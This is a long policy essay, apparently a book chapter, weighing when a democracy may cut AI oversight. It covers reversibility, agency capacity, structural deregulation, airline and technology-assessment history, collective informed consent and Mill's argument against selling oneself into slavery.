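Every decision rules out some options. A legislature that spends a year debating AI cannot spend that year on housing, and people who take one job give up another. If reversing a decision meant restoring the world exactly as it was, no decision would be reversible.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that any loss is irreversible in the trivial sense that time does not run backwards, so he argued that irreversibility deserves special weight only when the loss is serious. Society should then pay something to keep its options open, with the amount depending on the size and likelihood of the harm and on what the precaution costs. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) separates the loss of an option from the loss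 of something money cannot replace, such as a species. Both matter, but only the first is about control. If an unlicensed AI system causes a death, the loss is permanent, but the country may still be able to change its rules the next day.

Sunstein also stressed that precautions can cause irreversible losses of their own. A licensing rule might delay a diagnostic system for a year, and people whom the system would have saved may die in that time. Their deaths are as permanent as deaths that AI causes, and a fair assessment has to count both. But the country can still drop the rule next year, so keeping the rule is not a loss of control. If irreversible deaths were enough to make a policy a loss of control, any decision to set or not set a speed limit would be one.

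Delay destroys an option if the opportunity does not come back. Suppose AI developers would move abroad permanently unless the government repealed the rule immediately. In the example with a 7 per cent chance of danger, waiting would then score 0 instead of 9.3, and irreversible repeal, at 5.3, would be the better choice. American officials who warn of losing technological leadership implicitly make this kind of argument. It deserves the same scrutiny as a warning of disaster, and it needs evidence that the loss would happen and could not be reversed later.

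Opponents of deregulation can also try to bind their successors. Uekötter reports that when the German government and opposition negotiated over energy in 1993, they discussed writing a ban on new reactors into the constitution. A later parliament could then have allowed a new reactor only with two-thirds majorities in both chambers. The talks failed. Such a ban would fail May's condition of neutrality, since a minority could keep it in force. Dreier (1994), in *Grenzen demokratischer Freiheit im Verfassungsstaat*, gives the standard justification for making constitutions hard to amend, which is that the people create them in a special founding act and so rank them above ordinary law. That explains why a country might protect its basic political order this way. It is much less clear why energy policy, or a licensing rule for AI, should have the same protection. Anyone who objects to Government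 C's ten-year bar because it makes the decision hard to reverse should also object to a licensing rule that a simple majority cannot repeal.

### A workable version of the test

Given these objections, the most defensible version of the test is narrower than a requirement that every decision be reversible. A reduction in oversight leaves a democracy in control if a later ordinary majority could realistically restore oversight that works about as well before the danger that the rule addressed does large and lasting harm. By the same standard, a new regulation leaves a democracy in control if a later ordinary majority could realistically undo it before the loss of the benefits it blocks does large and lasting harm.

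The test for reversibility has to include how long it would take to restore oversight. Suppose officials need six months to notice a danger, parliament needs a year to bring back the rule, and the agency needs another six months to test the models already in use. Restoring oversight then takes two years, which is soon enough for a danger that builds up over a decade but too late for one that does its damage in eighteen months. A repeal can therefore be reversible for one risk but not for another, so critics have to say which risk they mean.

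Failing the test should not automatically rule out a decision, because democracies sometimes have to do things they cannot undo. Andrae's extreme example is war, where nobody can bring back the dead, but few people think this takes the decision away from elected governments. Bangert proposes that a society should prohibit an option outright only to avoid particularly large risks, and otherwise try to preserve its ability to revise decisions and compensate for their effects. In the same spirit, a government that makes an irreversible cut in regulation should have to explain why the expected benefits outweigh the lost option. For a reversible cut, it need only give the explanation that lawful procedure requires.

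Government A passes this test unless the models that developers release in the meantime can do lasting harm. Whether Government B passes depends on whether the agency could hire and train new testers before the danger arrived. Government C fails for any danger that might arrive within ten years, unless its successors find another way to restore effective oversight.

These judgements also assume that somebody would notice the danger. In the two-period example, reversible repeal scores 17 only because the government notices what has happened and restores the rule. If the government has a 50% chance of noticing in time, the score falls to 8. If it has no chance, the score is −1, the same as for irreversible repeal.

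## The view that the state must keep the capacity to see and act

On this view, an elected government may demand as little of AI developers as it likes, provided that public bodies can still notice trouble and respond to it. In the two-period example, once the government has reversibly repealed the rule, each ten-percentage-point increase in the chance of noticing the danger is worth 1.8. Before the repeal, the same increase is worth nothing, because the example assumes the rule prevents the danger whether or not anyone is watching. A government that repeals a rule therefore has more reason to fund monitoring than it had before.

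Shelanski (2018) reaches a similar conclusion about competition law in *Antitrust and Deregulation*. He argues that antitrust enforcement should strengthen as regulation weakens, because deregulation can leave gaps in the policing of markets.

### Weakening the rules and weakening the agency

In *Structural Deregulation* (2021), the law professors Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs explain how a president can stop an agency from doing its job without changing its rules. Structural deregulation erodes the staff, leadership, money, expertise and reputation that an agency needs to carry out any rule. They exclude ordinary policy differences and shifts in enforcement priorities, which they expect to change from one administration to the next. If a new government tells its AI agency to look for cyberattacks instead of biased hiring software, the agency has a different job but can still do it.

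The article describes five practices. Freeman and Jacobs (2025), in *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'*, found most of them in the first weeks of Trump's second term:

- Leaving an agency short of staff or without permanent leaders. Trump fired members of the National Labor Relations Board and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and neither body then had the quorum it needed for most of its formal work.
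- Sidelining experts. The administration demoted career environmental scientists and moved senior environmental lawyers at the Justice Department to immigration work.
- Shifting or withholding money. The White House froze most foreign aid, and also froze domestic grants and loans until a judge intervened.
- Busywork. A minister might, for example, order AI testers to write a new justification for every report they have ever published. That could fill a year without anyone forbidding a single test.
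- Damaging an agency's reputation. Trump called the leaders of the US Agency for International Development "radical lunatics", and the federal personnel office encouraged civil servants to move to the private sector.

The 2025 actions are imperfect examples of lawful erosion because Freeman and Jacobs consider some of them unlawful, and judges temporarily blocked several within weeks. The deliberate understaffing that the 2021 article finds under earlier presidents is a better example.

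Structural deregulation is hard to see because it has no obvious beginning. A repeal has a text and a date, so opponents know what to object to and when. An agency that loses one tester a month loses its ability to test models gradually, with no single day on which that ability ends. Ministers in every government also leave posts empty for innocent reasons, such as not having found a good candidate.

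An agency's loss of capacity is hard to challenge in court because American procedural law mostly leaves the running of an agency to its managers. Section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* makes an agency publish a proposed rule, take public comments and state the rule's basis and purpose, but it does not apply to "a matter relating to agency management or personnel". The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on procedure, wrote in *The Procedural and Practice Rule Exemption from the APA Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Requirements* (1992) that this clause "completely exempts" such matters from notice and comment. A separate clause exempts rules about how an agency organises itself. The road safety agency in *State Farm* had to defend its decision to drop the passive-restraint rule. If it had instead kept the rule and let its crash engineers leave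 without replacing them, section 553 would have required no explanation.

The exemption is sensible, since no office could function if every transfer needed a public consultation. Other laws only partly fill the gap. *Structural Deregulation* finds that the statutes protecting civil servants, limiting temporary appointments and preventing presidents from withholding money all allow workarounds. Courts also hesitate to second-guess how an agency spends its funds. Bednar (2025), in *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, finds one possible limit in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), where the Supreme Court wrote that a president cannot "choose to bind his successors by diminishing their powers". That case was about the power to dismiss officials, but Bednar sees no clear reason why the principle should stop a president from giving away control of an agency and still allow him to ruin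 it, since either leaves his successor with less power.

Structural deregulation is also hard to undo, because a successor has to spend time rebuilding instead of governing, and the people who left took their knowledge of the work with them. Even a quick change of mind may come too late. Bednar mentions nuclear safety workers whom the administration fired in early 2025 and then had trouble reaching when it wanted them back.

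### The parts of capacity

Bednar defines capacity as the expertise, experience and teamwork that let an agency choose between policies and get them through the required procedures. That definition suits an agency that writes rules, but overseeing AI takes more, and it helps to check six parts of this broader capacity separately.

| Part | A question that checks it | How it can fail on its own |
|---|---|---|
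| Access to information | Can officials obtain a model, its test results and reports of incidents? | Developers share only what they choose to share |
| Expertise | Can staff tell a sound safety test from a weak one? | Reports arrive and nobody can judge them |
| Legal authority | Can somebody order a developer to change or withdraw a model? | Officials can only write letters |
| Money and staff | Can the agency do this for every model that matters? | It tests three models out of 30 |
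| Independence | Would the agency report a finding that a developer or a minister disliked? | The finding stays in a drawer |
| Ability to rebuild | How long would it take to double the agency's work? | Nobody is left to train the recruits |

Other researchers make similar distinctions. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) separate a state's legitimacy from its ability, which includes the practical power to understand, inspect, enforce and adapt. They point out that a regulator can require a developer to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether the developer has complied. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) compare national AI policies, scoring legal force separately from resources because a binding duty often comes without a budget to enforce it. Their scores describe what governments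 have provided on paper, so a country could score well and still have an agency with many unfilled posts.

Oversight requires information to learn about a dangerous model, expertise to recognise the danger, and authority to stop the model. Suppose an agency has a 90 per cent chance of learning about the model, a 90 per cent chance of then recognising the danger, and a 20 per cent chance of then being able to stop the model. It will succeed about 16 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2). Perfect information would raise that only to 18 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of stopping the model would raise it to 32 per cent. A government can therefore gain very little by spending a lot on a capacity that is already strong.

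Each of the three can come from more than one source, though. A voluntary agreement can stand in for a legal right to information as long as the developer keeps to it. But a developer with something to hide has the most reason to withdraw, so the agreement may fail just when the agency needs it. Fire alarm oversight, which relies on tips from outsiders, can supply some of the missing information.

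Outsiders can supply expertise as well, but an agency needs some of its own to judge whether their advice is good. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, worked out the staff needed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI models. IFP assigned few people to measuring general capabilities, because companies already do that well, and expected other departments to help with tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it still wanted CAISI to check the companies' results.

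Authority is the hardest part to replace from outside government. A private laboratory can show that a competitor's model is dangerous, but it cannot order the model off the market. It could sue, but it would then be relying on a court's authority. An agency may not need a law written for AI if consumer protection or emergency powers already cover the problem, and a legislature can pass a new law if it has time.

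Money and staff can vary a good deal because they matter only for what they add to the other parts. Borrowed employees can fill a gap for a while, although IFP considers such arrangements piecemeal. The ability to rebuild capacity can substitute for having it now if a danger develops more slowly than the agency can train new testers.

An agency needs independence from developers wherever it relies on their word or goodwill. Independence from politicians is more awkward, because an elected government is supposed to direct its agencies. Bednar finds that the agencies with the most capacity are often the ones best insulated from politics, and cites research showing that capacity erodes as career staff lose autonomy. A proceduralist may object that insulated officials can frustrate voters. Bednar thinks this fear is misplaced, since federal executives told him in a survey that presidents and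 their representatives have the most influence over which rules agencies write. Officials are not neutral about their own agencies, but an agency can be partly insulated, for example by letting a minister decide what an AI agency should test but not what it reports finding.

### Airlines in 1978 and technology assessment in 1995

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the standard American example of dropping rules while keeping oversight. For forty years the Civil Aeronautics Board and its predecessor had decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The Act phased out those powers, and the board closed at the end of 1984. The change had support in both parties. A history from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes the contribution of Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat.

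Airlines could now set their own fares, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress had created in 1958, still regulated their safety. It kept its powers to certify aircraft, license pilots, inspect maintenance and ground planes, and the National Transportation Safety Board continued to investigate crashes.

By the number of rules or even agencies eliminated, the Act ranks among the largest cuts in American regulation. It still passes the capacity test easily, because Congress removed powers over prices and routes, not safety. Critics feared that competition would push airlines to save money on maintenance. Fatal accidents became rarer over the following decades, but aircraft also improved, so the accident record does not show how much the FAA contributed.

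Economic rules and safety oversight are rarely as separate in AI policy as they were for airlines. The tests that a licensing rule requires also show the state what a model can do, so repealing the rule is more like removing some of the FAA's inspections than like deregulating air fares. The airline example is good support for dropping rules about who may sell AI and at what price, but much weaker support for dropping safety tests.

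The FAA's later history shows that an agency can keep its legal powers and still lose its understanding of what it regulates. By the 2010s the FAA had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Boeing made flight-control software on the 737 MAX more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The software contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA had the authority to ground the plane throughout, but did so only after regulators in many other countries had acted. In the table's terms, the FAA kept its authority but fell short on expertise and independence.

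Congress lost a different kind of capacity when it closed its Office of Technology Assessment. It had founded the office in 1972 to explain technical subjects to legislators, under a board with equal numbers from both parties. The office produced about 750 reports, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, they stopped funding the office, and it closed in September 1995. The closure did not change any company's legal duties. Congress never repealed the law that established the office, so it still exists on paper, much as Government B's licensing rule does.

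The people who closed the Office of Technology Assessment argued, with some justification, that its reports often arrived too late for the votes they were supposed to inform, and that Congress could get similar advice from the Congressional Research Service, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) and the National Academies. The accounting office began a trial of technology assessments in 2002, but it did not set up a large dedicated science and technology team until 2019. In the meantime, Congress had fewer specialists of its own to question what companies and agencies told it.

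It is difficult to name a law that Congress got wrong because the office was gone. The office also had no power over industry. Its closure is therefore a clear example of losing capacity without deregulating, but a much weaker example of losing control. A legislature that closed such an office today, with no other source of independent advice on AI, would be taking a bigger risk than Congress took in 1995.

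### Support from people who want lighter rules

The capacity test can also appeal to people who are not seeking more regulation. IFP builds its case on the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan, which gives CAISI much of the work of tracking frontier AI. It wants "sound policy that supports innovation without ignoring risk", and it asks for money and staff for CAISI without proposing any new duty for developers. IFP calls its goal readiness, which requires a team with a mandate, access and technical skill. As evidence that the government lacked readiness, it cites the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Weeks later, the agency responsible for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks still did not have access to the model.

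The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from scepticism about sudden AI catastrophe and reach a similar position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change society over decades and oppose policies that try to keep powerful models in few hands. They prefer resilience, which means preparing now to cope with harms that nobody can predict, including through better monitoring of how AI fails and more technical expertise in government. Much of the protection they propose would come from outside the state, for instance from the companies that secure email and software. They can therefore accept a smaller testing agency than IFP can, as long as those defences work.

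Deregulators have their own reason to agree, because repealing rules also takes skilled staff. Under American law a repeal is itself a rulemaking. Bednar analysed more than 5,000 rulemakings under three presidents and over 115 million federal personnel records. He found that agencies with low capacity were less likely to finish their rules, even after he accounted for presidential control and the president's interest in the subject. Such agencies may therefore struggle to deregulate. Reason (2026), a free-market magazine, cites a review for the Cato Institute which found that a lack of political appointees hampered deregulation in Trump's first term. In early 2025 a Justice Department lawyer told a judge that his branch had received about 80 lawsuits since the inauguration while its staff had been cut in half.

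Bednar's data are about finishing rules, not spotting dangerous AI models, but they do show that cutting an agency's staff is a clumsy way to deregulate. Government B's licensing rule may stay in force because nobody is left who can draft a lawful repeal.

### Budgets, efficiency and authority

Every agency can say it needs more money to keep its capacity. The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that officials seek larger budgets and usually know the true cost of their work better than the legislators who pay for it. Senator Eric Schmitt, a Republican, is harsher. In the Yale Journal on Regulation, he writes of "legions of self-preserving bureaucrats" and favours using AI to prune federal rules. Independent estimates do not remove the problem. IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI is more than three times its budget for a minimal one, and it prepared both after talking to members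 of AI evaluation organisations, some of which might benefit from a larger budget.

The best answer is to measure what an agency can do. An outside auditor could give the agency an unfamiliar model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether it finds the ability within a month. If the agency succeeds, the legislature should be suspicious of requests for more staff. If it fails, the legislature still has to ask whether the agency lacks money or something else. Bednar says that building capacity doesn't always require more spending, and that the average agency suffers more from decades of neglect than from deliberate attack.

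Auditing performance also helps identify cuts that really are efficient. Freeman and Jacobs say they do not object to downsizing as such. Suppose Government B bought software that made each remaining tester ten times as productive. Its five testers could then examine all 30 models that developers release in a year, and the country would save on salaries without losing its capacity to test them. A critic who counted only the 95 job cuts would wrongly conclude that oversight had weakened. Somebody would still have to check the software, however, and the agency would lose some independence if the software came from one of the developers.

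Bednar asks how anyone can distinguish a budget cut that reflects a policy disagreement from one meant to hobble an agency. A court would need to make that distinction to punish sabotage, but the capacity test depends only on whether the agency can still do its work. A government can answer most of the objection by measuring this capacity before and after a cut and being willing to reverse the cut if performance collapses. If it refuses to measure, people have a reason to worry, even if the government only wanted to save money.

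A more serious difficulty is that an agency may find and fully understand a dangerous model but have no authority to do anything except publish a report. The report may still matter, because customers can stop buying, insurers can raise their prices and legislators can act. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes deciding in advance how to respond if certain capabilities or incidents appear, such as by tightening access or suspending use, so that a warning leads to action without a new debate. The paper offers no evidence yet that this works, and such a plan cannot bind a private developer unless it is backed by law.

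Supporters of the test therefore have to admit that it protects some rules as well as some agencies. Repealing developers' duty to report serious incidents is substantive deregulation, but it also makes it harder for the state to learn about those incidents. Likewise, repealing a power to inspect models or suspend them in an emergency both deregulates developers and weakens the state's capacity to see and act. A government can drop requirements about how developers build and sell AI and still pass the test, but it has to keep or replace the rules that let officials see and intervene. This restricts what voters may choose, though much less than a licensing system would.

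Government A passes the capacity test only if other laws still let its testers demand models from developers and let somebody stop a dangerous model. The same test applies to Government C, but the result lasts longer because C's bar runs for ten years. C passes if the bar covers only licences and the agency can suspend models under other laws, even though C has entrenched its decision. If the bar removes the only power to stop a model, C fails even if it hires more testers.

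A state with the full capacity to see and act may still choose to do nothing. Suppose A's testers report that a new model would help an amateur make a weapon. The minister could order the model's withdrawal, but reads the report and leaves it on sale. The state saw the danger and could have acted, so by this test it has not lost control. Voters can remove the minister for that decision, but only if they learn about the report.

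## The view that the public must know what it is giving up

Voters need information both before and after a government loosens the rules. On this view, a democracy may choose less oversight of AI only if the people who made the choice knew what they were giving up and had a real chance to refuse. The idea comes from medicine, where a procedure that would otherwise be an assault counts as treatment if the patient gives informed consent.

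### From the patient to the public

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent is fully informed when a competent patient receives full disclosure, understands it and agrees voluntarily. A patient with no medical training can therefore veto her doctors' recommendations, even by refusing a blood transfusion that would save her life. Plato thought that sick people should submit to physicians, and he used this as an argument against democracy. Medicine has since given patients more say, and those who believe the public must know what it is giving up want politics to require informed consent too.

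Supporters of this view cannot, however, give each citizen the veto that a patient has. A patient who refuses treatment mostly affects herself, whereas a citizen who vetoed the repeal of an AI rule would keep it in force for everyone. Governments don't ask each citizen's permission to change traffic rules, even though such changes can affect accident rates more than any single doctor could. Collective informed consent therefore has to mean agreement by a body that has the authority to decide for everyone, knows what it is giving up, and can say no.

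Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, points out that a patient who signs a consent form has already accepted the purpose of medicine, whereas people often dispute the purpose of a technology. Opponents of 3G phone masts, for example, objected to the radiation but also said that the masts were only a luxury, since the old network could carry their calls. Asveld adds that doctors usually describe a risk in one agreed way, because they test treatments under controlled conditions, while estimates of a technology's risk depend on assumptions about how people will use it. She concludes that technology needs more debate than medicine does, but that each individual should have a less decisive say. A debate on repealing an AI licence would then have to cover whether faster releases are worth having, as well as how dangerous the models are.

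### What each part of consent requires

Doctors cannot tell patients everything, so courts have used three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know. Applied to government, the first would let ministries decide for themselves how much to tell parliament, and the third is impossible with millions of voters. That leaves the second, under which a government would disclose what a reasonable legislator would want to know. If Government B tells parliament only that it is cutting 95 posts, it discloses the saving, but a reasonable legislator would also want to know that the agency will be able to test only three of the 30 models that developers release each year.

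Disclosing information is easier than making sure people understand it. Many people who join clinical trials overestimate the benefits and play down the risks even after a clear explanation. Some philosophers conclude that their consent is invalid. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think a fair opportunity to understand is enough. Only the second position is workable for a legislature, since nobody can test its members' understanding before they vote. Observers can check whether members had a fair opportunity, for instance by looking at how many days they had to read the bill and whether the agency's testers could answer their questions in public.

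Consent must also be voluntary. Philosophers generally call a threat coercive if carrying it out would do a person serious harm, measured against either her present situation or the one she is entitled to. A developer that threatens to move abroad unless parliament repeals the licence is free to leave, so parliament's decision may be reluctant but is still voluntary. It would be coercion if the developer threatened to break its contracts and shut down systems that hospitals depend on. Legislatures can also put pressure on themselves. Suppose the repeal is one clause of a budget that must pass by midnight if the state is to pay pensions. A vote for the budget then shows little about what members thought of the clause. Legislatures often bundle measures, and condemning every bundle would be absurd, but members should at least have been able to demand a separate vote on the repeal.

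Finally, whoever consents must have the authority to do so. Voters delegate most decisions to representatives, so a legislature can agree to a repeal on their behalf. A minister who quietly stops enforcing a licensing law has not asked the legislature for its consent. Downes's *When One Affects Many* summarises a similar argument by Anouk Ruhaak for collective consent about data. Ruhaak wants a fiduciary, who is legally bound to put people's interests first, to manage their data rights. She thinks consent is meaningless unless people can opt out.

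A citizen can opt out of national AI policy only by emigrating. The nearest equivalent is a later vote, which Government C rules out for ten years. The right to leave a clinical trial may be one that nobody can sign away in advance, which gives some support for objecting to C. However, according to the encyclopedia, a vote for a candidate cannot be taken back. Such a vote normally binds people only until the next election, while C's bar would bind two or three later parliaments that never agreed to it.

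### New technology as a social experiment

The philosopher John Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), compares the launch of the iPhone with that of a new cancer drug. Regulators would have required about a decade of trials for the drug. Nobody asked for anything similar for smartphones, though their effects were just as uncertain and they went on to change how billions of people live.

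In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment and argued that it needs the informed consent of its subjects. Where engineers cannot identify everyone at risk, Martin and Schinzinger set two conditions. Somebody must have distributed the information a rational person would need, widely and in an understandable form. A group representing people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to the risk must then have consented on their behalf.

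Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agrees that introducing a new technology is a social experiment but questions the requirement of informed consent. He argues that if the representative group must be unanimous, a few people could block a technology however large its benefits to society. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result still counts as informed consent. He also objects that the information a rational person would need may not exist, since some risks of a new technology are entirely unknown.

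Van de Poel's point about unanimity is hard to answer, but unknown risks are less of a problem than he suggests. Bioethicists generally accept a patient's consent if she wasn't told about a side effect only because nobody had discovered it yet. A legislature can likewise accept an unknown risk if officials tell it that the risk is unknown, but not if they present a lack of evidence as proof of safety. Agreeing to unknown risks does come close to the blanket consent that bioethicists distrust, in which a patient lets her doctor do whatever he thinks best. That is a reason to put an expiry date on the decision and monitor its effects.

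Van de Poel replaces individual consent with 16 conditions for a responsible experiment. They include informing the people affected, getting approval from "democratically legitimized bodies", and letting people influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Because a majority could still sacrifice a minority, he adds protection for vulnerable people and a fair distribution of hazards and benefits. He does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and he allows exceptions to any of them for strong reasons.

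Two more of his conditions matter a great deal when a government cuts oversight. Somebody must monitor the experiment, and it must be possible to change or stop it. If Government A drops the licence but its testers can still examine models, the country may learn from the results. Government B lets an experiment continue even though its agency can no longer observe most of it.

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, denies that introducing a technology is a genuine experiment. A laboratory experimenter controls a system from outside, but nobody stands outside a technology that depends on laws, institutions and the people who operate it. Kroes is right, and this makes consent harder to establish. A parliament that repeals an AI rule changes a system it belongs to while consenting on behalf of everyone else in it. Medical researchers may not approve their own trials, which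 is why ethics committees exist. Supporters of collective consent therefore need an independent body, such as a national audit office, to check what the government told parliament.

### A United Nations test for taking protection away

International human rights law has a similar test. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights monitors a treaty, or covenant, under which states promise to realise rights such as social security progressively. Paragraph 42 of the Committee's General Comment 19 (2008) sets out a strong presumption against deliberately reducing social security that a state has already granted. A state that does so must prove that it considered all alternatives with the greatest care and that the cut is justified in light of all the covenant's rights and the full use of the state's available resources. The Committee then considers six factors, which the table applies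 to Government A.

| What the Committee examines | What Government A would have to show |
|---|---|
| Whether the cut had a reasonable justification | A benefit, such as earlier access to useful models |
| Whether the state comprehensively examined alternatives | That it considered, say, licensing only the riskiest models or suspending the rule for two years |
| Whether affected groups genuinely participated | That it heard developers and customers, but also people whom a faulty model could injure |
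| Whether the cut discriminates, directly or indirectly | That the added risk would not fall mainly on one group, such as disabled job applicants |
| Whether it has a sustained impact on the right, an unreasonable impact on rights already acquired, or leaves anyone below a minimum essential level | That the harm would not outlast the repeal, and that other laws still give people basic protection |
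| Whether an independent national body reviewed the cut | That somebody outside the government checked its case |

Winning a fair election and repealing the rule lawfully does not establish any of this. A might pass this test easily if it published a study of the alternatives and held open hearings, or fail it badly if it announced the repeal one evening and voted the next morning. The proceduralist would treat the two cases alike as long as both were lawful.

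The test does not transfer perfectly to AI regulation. The Committee presumes that cuts are wrong because states have promised to move towards fuller social rights, but no comparable treaty commits them to ever stricter AI licensing. The presumption would therefore favour whatever rule existed first, contrary to May's condition of neutrality. A legislature could drop the presumption and still ask the six questions. Even then, participation is weaker than consent, since a government can listen to affected groups and overrule them. The participation requirement is also fragile. In 2012, during the austerity that followed the financial crisis, the Committee's chair sent states a letter with a shorter list of criteria, which included necessity and non-discrimination but not the participation of affected groups.

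### What voters do not know

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why it can be rational for voters to remain ignorant. Suppose the better AI policy is worth $1,000 to a voter and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Studying the policy is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her, unless she enjoys it or cares about the policy's effect on others. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels go further, arguing that most people vote according to group and party loyalties and often take their policy opinions from the party they already support.

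Most laws, including those on tax, farming and defence, would therefore fail a strict standard of informed consent. So would the AI licence that Government A repealed, unless voters understood it unusually well when parliament adopted it. The standard therefore cannot distinguish repeals that involve a loss of oversight from those that do not.

The European Union's AI Act shows that new regulation has the same problem. In *From Technocracy to Democracy*, Unver finds that expert bodies largely settle what the Act leaves open, including how much risk is acceptable. Private standards organisations write detailed technical requirements, and the law presumes that a company following them complies with the Act. Industry and technical specialists dominate this work, and ordinary citizens have little part in it. Anyone who objects that the public never understood a repeal of these requirements has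 to admit that this was also true of their adoption.

Regulation and deregulation should therefore meet the same standard, but there is good reason to be stricter about any decision that reduces information. If parliament adopts a duty to report AI incidents and the duty proves pointless, the reports will help show that. But if abolishing the duty is a mistake, parliament may never get the evidence to see it. The same reasoning applies to a new regulation that makes test results secret.

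A government that cuts a programme for detecting AI-assisted weapons research is justified in keeping secret exactly what it will no longer detect. But officials and companies also have less respectable reasons for secrecy. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, drawing on the European Commission adviser Paul Nemitz, describes how governments are reluctant to reveal the methods and performance of the surveillance technology they buy, while trade-secret law shields the companies that sell it. A committee of legislators with security clearance can examine the details, as many parliaments already arrange for their intelligence services, and the public can have a less specific account. For AI systems whose individual decisions nobody can explain, Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, similarly suggests publishing stable principles that state what the system is meant to do and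 what it will not do.

Disclosure cannot give people abroad or people not yet born a say in a decision. Someone in Kenya may be harmed by a model that an American legislature decided not to test, even though she had no vote. A commissioner can speak for future generations, but they did not appoint her and cannot correct her. Almost every important law affects such people without their agreement, so whether a decision is acceptable cannot depend on consent alone. A government can still consider their interests and make decisions that future people can reverse.

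### The duty that survives

The usual reply to voter ignorance is that representatives can consent on the voters' behalf, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. A legislator has staff and committees to help her study a bill, and she has much more reason to study it than Downs's voter does because her vote might decide the matter. Many legislators nevertheless vote on bills they have not read.

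Another reply is that voters do not need to understand a policy in advance, because they can judge its results at the next election. Achen and Bartels doubt this too. They found that beach towns in New Jersey turned against President Woodrow Wilson in 1916 after a series of shark attacks he could hardly have prevented, though other researchers have disputed the finding. Judging by results works especially badly for cuts in oversight, because the cuts may hide the results. If nobody records AI incidents, voters can't blame the government for an increase in them.

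Citizens' assemblies deal with ignorance more directly. Ireland chose 99 people at random to consider whether to change the country's constitution on abortion. They heard evidence over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 and recommended a change, which about two-thirds of voters approved in a 2018 referendum. An assembly on AI could show what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn. But nobody elected its members, so they can advise the public but cannot consent on its behalf. Holding an assembly for every budget cut would also be impractical.

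A weaker duty not to conceal remains. Doctors may sometimes leave out details, for instance when a patient asks not to hear them, but they may not lie to her, and they usually may not deliberately mislead her with true statements. Similarly, a government that cuts AI oversight must tell the legislature what it knows about the abilities the state will lose, whether to find things out, judge them or intervene. It must do this early enough before the vote for members to refuse, and it must not mislead them or the public. This duty requires more of the government than the legal duty to give reasons, which mostly doesn't cover staffing and doesn't bind legislatures. Voters need not understand the policy or even follow the debate, so the duty is much less demanding for them than informed consent would be.

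Outsiders can check whether a government met this duty by comparing what officials told the minister with what the minister told parliament. Suppose officials write that a cut will leave the agency able to test only three models a year, and the minister tells parliament that the cut will not affect testing. She has failed in this duty, even if the cut was wise. A minister who wants a stricter licence fails in the same way if she hides an estimate that it will delay medical systems.

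If the duty covered only what a government knows, the government could avoid it by not finding out what a cut would do. The government must therefore make a reasonable effort to find out, with more effort for larger risks. This requires some of the expertise that the capacity test protects, because an agency that has lost its specialists may be unable to tell parliament what another round of cuts would do.

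Government A passes if it told parliament that models would reach the public without a required test, and whether its testers could still demand to see them. Even if Government B gave parliament the correct figures, people may assume that a licensed model has been tested, because the licensing rule remains in force. If the agency licenses untested models, B has to correct that assumption publicly. Government C can be completely open with the present parliament, but it cannot get the consent of the later parliaments that its bar will bind.

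The duty to inform the public also does not prevent a parliament from openly ending oversight. After a year of hearings, its members could vote to abolish the licence, the agency and every power to stop a dangerous model, knowing exactly what they were doing.

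## The view that some oversight may not be given up at all

Some people would say that a parliament has no right to end AI oversight, even after a year of open hearings, because a majority may make almost any decision about AI except one that ends its ability to make such decisions. The idea is older than AI, and its supporters can draw on moral philosophy, constitutional theory and human rights law.

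### Selling oneself into slavery

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He would let people take serious risks with their own lives as long as they knew the risks. For example, he wanted sellers to label poisonous drugs but opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would always be expensive and would sometimes keep the drug from people with a legitimate use for it. A modern deregulator could make a similar argument against licensing AI models.

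Mill held that a person may not sell himself into slavery. We normally leave people's choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, so that reason no longer applies. Mill objected only to giving up freedom altogether, and he acknowledged that ordinary life constantly requires people to accept particular limits on it.

The same reasoning can apply to a majority. Its decisions deserve respect partly because they let people govern themselves as equals, and that reason cannot support a decision to end self-government. The case against the majority is in one respect stronger, because the person in Mill's example sells only himself into slavery, whereas a majority also takes self-government away from those who voted against it and those too young to vote. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that a free system would let people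 sell themselves into slavery, but he could still object to their selling other people.

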